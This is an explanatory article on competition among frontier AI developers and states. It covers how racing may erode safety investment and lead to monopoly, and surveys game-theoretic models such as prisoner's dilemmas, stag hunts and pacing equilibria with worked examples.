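# The race to build advanced AI first: pressure on safety and the risk of a lasting monopoly

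## What the race is and why people fear it

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Economists call a contest a race when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, as when two firms pursue the same patent, and many people inside and outside the industry see AI development that way. They fear that developers in a hurry will skip the testing, safeguards and research that keep their systems from doing harm. They also fear that the winner will use its lead to shut everyone else out permanently. People tend to raise these fears together, but the two rest on different premises, and either could be right while the other is wrong.

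### Who is racing, and towards what

In December 2026, most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are American. In September, Connor Martin named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top four in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Meta also trains models, and that same month it joined those four and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. States compete too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with different incentives. It is less clear what would count as coming first. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the columnist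 Siegler (2026) lists several possible goals, including talent, the best models and the top test scores. Three meanings matter for the fears about safety and a lasting monopoly: first to release a product, first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), and first to automate AI research, so that AI systems build their own successors.

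A company that is first to release a product can lose its lead within months. The other two goals sound more final, and some writers use the word "race" only for contests with a finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. For them, the finish is a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for a race that never ends, in which companies only try to stay ahead of one another. Such a race would still press everyone to hurry, but a permanent winner would be much less likely.

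### Why developers might spend too little on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, laid out the safety argument for companies. In condensed form it has four premises:

1. Arriving first brings a much larger reward than arriving second.
2. Safety work slows a developer down, because it takes chips, money and researchers that could have gone into speed.
3. A developer bears only part of the harm that an unsafe system would do.
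4. No developer can count on its rivals to slow down when it does.

If all four hold, each developer spends less on safety than it would if it could trust the others to match its spending. The resulting systems are riskier than the developers or anyone else wanted.

The reward for speed depends on a first-mover advantage, a benefit that a firm gets only because it arrived before its rivals. The first company into a market can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and hire scarce researchers before anyone else does. Askell and colleagues do not take this advantage for granted, because a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research without paying for it and enters the market knowing more about what customers and regulators want. Some economists think the benefits of coming late often outweigh those of coming first. The paper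 therefore analyzes the pessimistic case, in which speed brings at least a moderate reward. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. Spending on that scale suggests that investors expect large returns, but it does not show that those returns will go mainly to whoever is first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that ignoring safety makes AGI quicker and easier to develop. The argument that racing puts pressure on safety needs only a weaker claim, that a dollar spent on safety work adds less speed than the same dollar spent elsewhere. Hurry also harms safety research even when nobody cuts it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces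 it. Defenders of racing reply that researchers need the more capable models to learn how to control them, so slower development would slow safety research too.

The premise about harm rests on the idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which in 2018 recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake part whose failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Pedestrians can't punish a carmaker by going elsewhere, as buyers can. A large AI disaster would be an extreme case, since the damage could exceed what the company or its insurer could pay.

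The economist Gan (2026) shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that developers have less reason to be careful than it seems, even though a catastrophe would ruin them along with everybody else. Suppose three equal companies would all lose everything in a catastrophe, and one of them speeds up, adding a little to the danger. It counts the added risk to its own third of the industry but ignores the risk to the other two thirds and to the public. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

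Other industries also reward speed, but drug companies do not normally keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. Those pressures looked weaker for AI in 2019, partly because neither customers nor regulators could easily tell how safe a model was.

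Competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists some of the ways this can happen: rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and he also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom "is very real". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who says it does in a given setting has to show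 it there.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The predicament in the safety argument is known in game theory as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who present them as a fair statement of a view they reject. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

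| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2 when each could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 to account for the danger of catastrophe, but racing is still the better choice because 1 is more than 0. Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks the companies see their own position in much the same way, and that none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

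*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, objects that the table is right only while the danger is small. Suppose that winning with a safe system is worth W, a disaster is worth −D, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability q. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A side that races alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent for someone who weighs the two equally. Above it, neither side wants to race if the other is holding back. The game is then a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it.

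This changes the remedy more than the fear, because mutual racing is also stable in a stag hunt. A side that holds back against a racing rival gives up the prize and is still exposed to the disaster. In UChicago Harris' *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* (2026), the economist Wioletta Dziuda gives the same reason why firms might race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off: catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. In a stag hunt, the players need a way to check on each other, and punishment matters less. The threshold also depends on what each player believes. A company confident in its own safety methods may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma while its critics think it is in a stag hunt. In the post's basic model, disaster is equally likely whether one side races or both do, which leaves out the corner-cutting that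 the safety argument is about.

### How a winner might shut others out

The monopoly argument needs no accident and no shortcut. It would apply to a perfectly careful winner:

1. One developer gets ahead.
2. Its lead lasts or grows, because followers cannot catch up fast enough.
3. The developer can turn the lead into a barrier, by taking up the scarce chips and talent, by tying in customers, or in the extreme case by force.
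4. Rivals, customers and governments cannot remove the barrier afterwards at reasonable cost.

The result is lock-in. The milder form is a familiar kind of commercial monopoly, but over a technology that most of the economy may come to need. The strong form is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

Leads in technology usually shrink as others copy the leader, so the argument that one company could gain a lasting monopoly depends on a reason why this lead would grow. The reason usually given is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this has begun across the industry and has driven much faster progress since about the summer of 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay on regulation, adds that AI now writes most of the code at major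 AI companies. Writing code is a large part of AI research, though researchers also have to decide what to try next.

Gan's scenario follows AI from the point where it can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, with capability scored from 0 to 1. At full speed this takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and only 3 for the second. A rival on the same path but three months behind would trail by about 4 percent of the scale when the leader is three months in, and by half the scale when the leader finishes. The gap in capability grows more than tenfold even though the delay stays the same. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and the scenario assumes the acceleration. If it did happen, the first project to build AGI might be able to decide what came next for the world, according to Forethought's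 *AGI and World Government*, including whether to hand some of its power back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lead would be so useful. AI far ahead of its rivals might dominate them, but a small lead may not be enough at any level of capability. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, and governments can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. These options protect a rival state better than a rival company, which has no military force to threaten the leader with. But if the leader is a company, its government can tax, regulate or break it up, as long as the government remains more powerful than the company. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether anyone could build a large enough lead.

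The two arguments also reinforce each other. A permanent monopoly would be about the largest first-mover advantage possible, so developers who believe one is achievable have more reason to hurry, even if they are mistaken.

### More rivals or fewer

The obvious ways to ease the race and to prevent a monopoly conflict with each other. Adding competitors may worsen the race. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm shifts effort from safety to speed as more firms enter. Removing competitors may create a monopoly. Forethought considers the extreme case, a merger of all Western AGI efforts into one project. Racing between Western companies would mostly stop, but so would the pressure to sell the best systems to outsiders, and fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing inside the project. Forethought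 tentatively concludes that the merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls the question very unclear.

Even a careful company adds to the race by staying in front. Amodei admits that a leader has more influence on the industry's safety practices but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Askell and colleagues suggest a partial solution that changes what companies compete on, not how many compete. Firms can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete on research and products. But keeping such an agreement is another prisoner's dilemma, because each firm could gain an advantage by breaking it.

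### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show which premises matter and what follows from them, but not whether the premises are true of any actual company. Experiments put people into a game with the structure of a race and observe what they do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This is evidence about people under competitive pressure, but the players had no engineers, regulators or shareholders to answer to. Researchers have also run such games with AI agents in place of people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that the agents play more extreme strategies than humans do, which makes them doubtful substitutes for people.

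The race for the atomic bomb and competition in older industries had real stakes, but such cases are few, and none involved a technology that could do its own research. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence about safety shortcuts. However, when a company shortens a test or weakens a promise, there is rarely a reliable account of why, and nobody can see how the same company would act without rivals. Market data can show how long leads in AI have lasted so far, but past leads will be a poor guide if AI research begins to speed itself up.

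Statements and agreements are evidence of what insiders believe, or want others to think they believe. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but they also have interests, and a company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita notes that a firm may favour industry-wide rules because such rules would spare it from sacrificing safety to keep up.

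## Models in which developers choose once between speed and safety

The simplest mathematical models of the race reduce years of decisions to one. Each developer chooses a balance between speed and safety once and cannot change it in response to rivals. Real companies revise their plans all the time, and some models allow for that, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms choose a new speed at every moment. But single-choice models are simple enough that anyone can trace a conclusion to the assumption behind it. This is useful because these models reach different conclusions about whether additional competitors make the race more dangerous.

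### A race won by capability minus caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum μ that represents its skill at building AI. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects this risk, because the other teams never finish.

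A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that enmity can be low simply because coming first is not worth much more than coming second. By the same reasoning, a team that expects a winning rival to shut it out of the market for good has high enmity even if it bears the rival no ill will.

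Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and picks a safety level s. To overtake it, the rival must make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety level has to fall just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

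The highest safety level at which the leader still wins the race is therefore Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or higher, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the rival, compared with 0.3 if the leader won. When the leader chooses 0.4, the two outcomes are worth the same to the rival, so it has no incentive to lower its safety level to win. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The rival would then get nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept any risk short of certain disaster to win.

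The leader always wins this race, but it can be more careful when its rival is further behind, so a longer lead is safer. Someone worried about monopoly would like the runner-up to catch up, but in this model that makes a disaster more likely.

### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

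| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. When teams know nothing, a small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens a fifth of the time with five teams rather than half the time with two. When teams know everything, the risk rises because having more teams brings the runner-up closer to the leader. The average gap between them is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. Only the runner-up puts pressure on the leader, so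 a merger between two teams further behind would not change the risk unless it produced a stronger runner-up.

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a corner would win it the race. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak teams, which realise that they can't win by being careful. This creates an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. If capability matters much more than caution, for example with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. The winner takes risks only if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

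In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the top row was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that release their models and compare them on public tests are nearer the bottom row. In the paper's model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability rather than precautions, so the result doesn't support secrecy in general. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

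Reducing enmity always helps, and enmity is easier to change than the technology. Bova and colleagues use the model to examine a windfall clause, in which every competitor promises to give away a large part of any enormous profits it makes. In the case with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, if all teams pledge half of the winnings and value a donated dollar at 60 percent of one they keep, their effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.32. Losing becomes less bad for the rival, so it has less reason to take risks. The clause would take effect only once everyone had joined, so that firms would not hold back until others signed. Enforcement is the weak point, because a winner with that much money might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to collect it.

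### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI turns out catastrophic but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so the industry as a whole shifts resources away from safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

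When the number of firms is below a critical point, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there. Above that point, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to its builder, a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever builds AGI. The builder can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so a firm that could decide for the whole industry would not build it. But if the others are going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out can expect −90, which is worse than −20, because the catastrophe would hit it too.

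The same critical point determines whether bigger budgets for every firm make AGI safer or more dangerous. They make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many, and in both cases AGI arrives sooner. This complicates proposals to limit computing power, since a limit could do harm in a concentrated market. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a better answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support the remaining ones, so that they can work on safety as well as new capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments".

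Another possible remedy is for one firm to commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety. If the other firms believe it, their best response is to slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. But they have reason to doubt the commitment, because the firm gains if its rivals slow down and it then quietly speeds up. A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. But it would also add a competitor, so the benefit depends on the project staying cautious, and a government that wanted to beat another country might not build a cautious one.

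### When more competitors reduce the risk

Polborn, one of the three creators of this model, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), developers choose how loosely to restrict a technology, for example how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive, but there is a threshold somewhere beyond a safe level that nobody knows in advance, and crossing it causes a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be more careful than competing ones. The danger is greatest with two competitors, and each additional one reduces it or leaves it unchanged.

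Suppose each developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. The outcome also depends on how much a stronger product improves a developer's chance of winning. In the middle column of the table, a developer whose product is twice as strong as a rival's is 8 times as likely to win. In the right-hand column, even a slight edge nearly guarantees a win. The figures come from Polborn's formula for the least dangerous equilibrium, which is the safest set of choices from which no developer wants to depart.

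| Number of developers | Risk when strength matters moderately | Risk when a slight edge nearly decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

When many developers compete, each gains less from loosening the restrictions a little, because doing so is less likely to decide who wins. The main harm to the developer does not shrink in the same way, since, as Polborn notes, dying is just as bad for a player no matter how many others die.

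Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because their models differ on whose recklessness can cause the disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless team does harm only if it wins, so a team with many rivals can take risks that will probably never matter. In Polborn's, every developer releases a product, and the least restricted one can ruin everybody even if it loses the competition. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits AI better if the threat is a single overwhelmingly powerful system built by whoever gets there first, while Polborn's fits better if any of several companies could release a model that helps people make weapons.

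Even then, the reassuring result depends on how much new competitors want to win. All developers end up with the same restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict those can be. Polborn holds that developer's eagerness fixed when adding competitors, but a newcomer who cared more about winning than anyone already in the race could still make it more dangerous. With any number of developers, there is also a worse equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions. Once one developer has done so, the others gain no safety by being careful and only fall behind.

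### Two players and a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, model the race as two countries that each choose either to follow a baseline path or to accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. The same mathematics would apply to two companies. Exactly one player develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

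| | Player 2: baseline | Player 2: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: baseline** | Both: 0.5A + 0.5B | Player 1: xA + (1 − x)B − c; Player 2: (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| **Player 1: accelerates** | Player 1: (1 − x)A + xB − c; Player 2: xA + (1 − x)B − c | Both: 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating improves a player's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. If the gain is larger than the cost,

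(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both players accelerate. If the cost is larger, mutual restraint is stable too, and the game is a stag hunt. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that the gain is 2. With a cost of 1, acceleration is the only rational choice. With a cost of 3, the players could settle on restraint.

The players could also still settle on racing, however high the cost c. Once one player is accelerating, the other bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so c does not affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a stronger version of this effect in a model of when to deploy AGI. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines the timing, and its size does not deter anyone.

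This result depends on the RAND model's assumption that both players lose c if either accelerates, even if the one that held back develops AGI first. Restraint by one side alone therefore does not reduce the danger. If the loss instead occurs only when an accelerating player wins, as with disasters in *Racing to the Precipice*, a player who holds back against an accelerating rival has a chance x of winning with a safe system and avoiding the loss. With the numbers above, holding back then becomes the better reply once c exceeds 8, and neither player accelerates. Which version is more realistic depends on the danger. A careful winner would prevent an accident with its own AGI, but it could not undo a war that the other side's haste had already provoked.

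Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications. Both players have the same information and the same view of the risks, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which income earned before AGI arrives can make restraint easier to sustain.

### How much trust restraint requires

Where restraint is possible but not guaranteed, a player has to judge what the other will do. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more willing to invest properly in safety:

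- High trust: it thinks its rivals will probably do the same.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone does.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- Shared downside: it does badly if everyone cuts corners.

They combine these into one test. A company should be careful if that has a higher expected value than cutting corners, given how likely it thinks its rivals are to be careful. With the RAND payoffs, a player should hold back if its confidence that its rival will do the same is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost. If the gain is 2, the player must be more than two thirds sure of its rival when the cost is 3, but only more than 10 percent sure when the cost is 20. When the cost is 1, it should accelerate even if it is certain its rival will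 hold back.

A larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, though it cannot remove racing as a stable outcome. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when companies disagree about the danger, because the more worried ones have less reason to trust the rest. They also expect it to be harder in a close contest, where a small cut in safety is more likely to change who comes first. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one.

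Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the five conditions leave out some practical difficulties. Investment in safety comes in degrees, so there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A company can also break an agreement by accident because it failed to foresee the effects of its small safety budget. However, Askell and colleagues think that models with a single choice are too pessimistic overall, because companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against those that cheat.

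### When safety is more than a cost

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every precaution lowers a team's score. Askell and colleagues consider the possibility that buyers may prefer a safe product, in which case precautions could help a company win. Customers who pay more for safe systems increase the reward for being careful, even for a company whose rivals aren't. Fines, lawsuits and customers who avoid unsafe systems all reduce the reward for cutting corners. With enough of this pressure, companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

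But customers can reward safety only when they can see it, and waiting for products to fail is a poor way to learn about catastrophic faults. The objection is also much weaker for a race to AGI than for a race to sell products. If one system would put its owner years ahead of everyone else, the owner could gain more by using it to undermine competitors or seize resources than by pleasing customers, so the market would have little influence over the system's safety.

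*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to launch an AI system now or later. Launching first wins a larger share of the market, but the system may be unsafe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. A launch reveals whether the system is safe, while a firm that waits must rely on its own, less certain tests. If the advantage of being first is large, both firms may launch too early, in some cases only because each fears missing out. If tests are unreliable and the two systems are likely to share flaws, each firm would prefer the other to launch first so that it can learn from the result.

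In the second case, fewer firms launch early than would be best for their combined profits. This may not hurt the public, because Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best for no firm to launch early. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. If the first launch did irreversible harm, a firm that waited would learn of the danger too late to benefit. The waiting game is therefore more plausible for ordinary product failures than for the disasters that people in this debate fear most.

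Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that whatever a firm spends on safety comes out of its effort to advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can instead draw on the chips it uses to serve customers. The lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service the customers can lose. If the extra safety research uses only the customers' share, the lab reaches every level of capability on the same date as before.

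In Gan's main scenario, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a lower starting estimate of the danger. That is within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also takes computing power from capability research. The figures depend on how well extra safety research works, which nobody knows, but they show that a developer can be safer without falling behind technically. However, Gan models a single lab. In a race, the customers it turned away could go to a rival and help pay for that rival's next model.

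## Models in which developers watch and answer each other

A developer that can see what its rivals are doing can slow down for as long as they do and speed up again if they don't, an option that the single-choice models leave out. The threat of speeding up again can make restraint worthwhile even for companies that care only about their own profits. Whether it works in an AI race depends mainly on how dangerous the race is and how soon rivals notice when one of them speeds up.

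### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each choose, at any moment, a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions also advance, and the model represents their progress as a safety threshold, the highest capability the world can handle without danger. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't influence.

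There is no risk while the more capable firm, the leader, is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster ends their profits for good. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold. It depends on the leader's position, not its speed, so a leader that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

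Until a disaster happens, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. When both firms race, the profits of each grow at the rate α − β, because its own progress adds α and its rival's takes away β. When both advance at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β).

A firm with the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level race until they reach the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause and wait for safety to catch up. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and be exposed to the hazard for too long. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when, if ever, to slow down and let it catch up. So even firms that follow the pacing strategy may race to disaster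 if they start with safety too far behind.

### When restraint pays and when it lasts

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace forever, they face no hazard, and each firm's future is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

for every unit of current profit, where r is the rate at which firms discount the future. If they race forever, profits grow faster but the hazard may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of the whole race in one number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. Racing is then worth

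1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing pays at least as well when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. Joint pacing is worthwhile once the hazard they avoid is at least as large as that lost growth.

Let α be 2, β be 1, r be 3 and g be 0.5. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. With an effective hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3, or about 0.43, so both firms prefer to race. With an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.34, so both prefer to pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same at an effective hazard of 0.5.

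Each firm controls only its own speed, however. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own growth at the rate (1 − g)α and gets no relief from its rival's progress. This loss is larger than the (1 − g)(α − β) it would bear if both slowed down, so over a range of hazards the firms would gain from slowing down together but neither would gain from slowing down alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy is stable |
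|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the middle range the game is a stag hunt, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example in which one firm has a small lead. The hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has a capability of 0.1. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it races at once. If it slows down and lets the rival catch up, its payoff is 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and, by the same formula, about 0.370 if the rival joins it in pacing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

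In the RAND model in the previous section, no shared cost was large enough to make racing unstable. A large enough hazard can do so in this model because the danger depends only on the leader, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer for a while without its rival's help. A firm that is level with its rival cannot do this, since the rival would take the lead and create the same danger. Above the upper limit, always racing fails as a strategy because it is the wrong choice for a firm that is ahead.

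The formulas depend on the exponential profit function, but the main comparison holds for a much wider class of profit functions. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the hazard never gets too high, permanent pacing is stable exactly when both firms always do better from pacing than from mutual racing. The firms sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops. Cooperation is not always safe, though, because if the hazard is moderate and firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing.

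### What rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. In a variant of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the lag and gain a lead that its rival never closes. If the hazard is in the middle range and never rises above it, pacing is stable only when the lag is short enough. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.9 allows a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, and a hazard of 0.6 allows only about 0.09. These units don't correspond to months or years, but pacing requires much quicker detection when the race is less dangerous. Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below the middle range, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above that range.

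Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. But in this variant, a hidden model is harmless until its owner deploys it. Accidents with internal systems, which the variant omits, would give outsiders another reason to want access.

Delay does more damage in an earlier model by the same economists. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never restart, and the danger lasts only while at least one firm is developing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where going further would not be worth the risk even for a firm that wrongly expected its rival to stand still. Each is willing to stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing forever becomes stable,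 and disaster is then certain. With faster but imperfect news, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they develop too far while they wait.

The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. When the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and endless racing can both be stable, but quicker detection can make immediate stopping unstable. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it may wait when it would otherwise have stopped unconditionally. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

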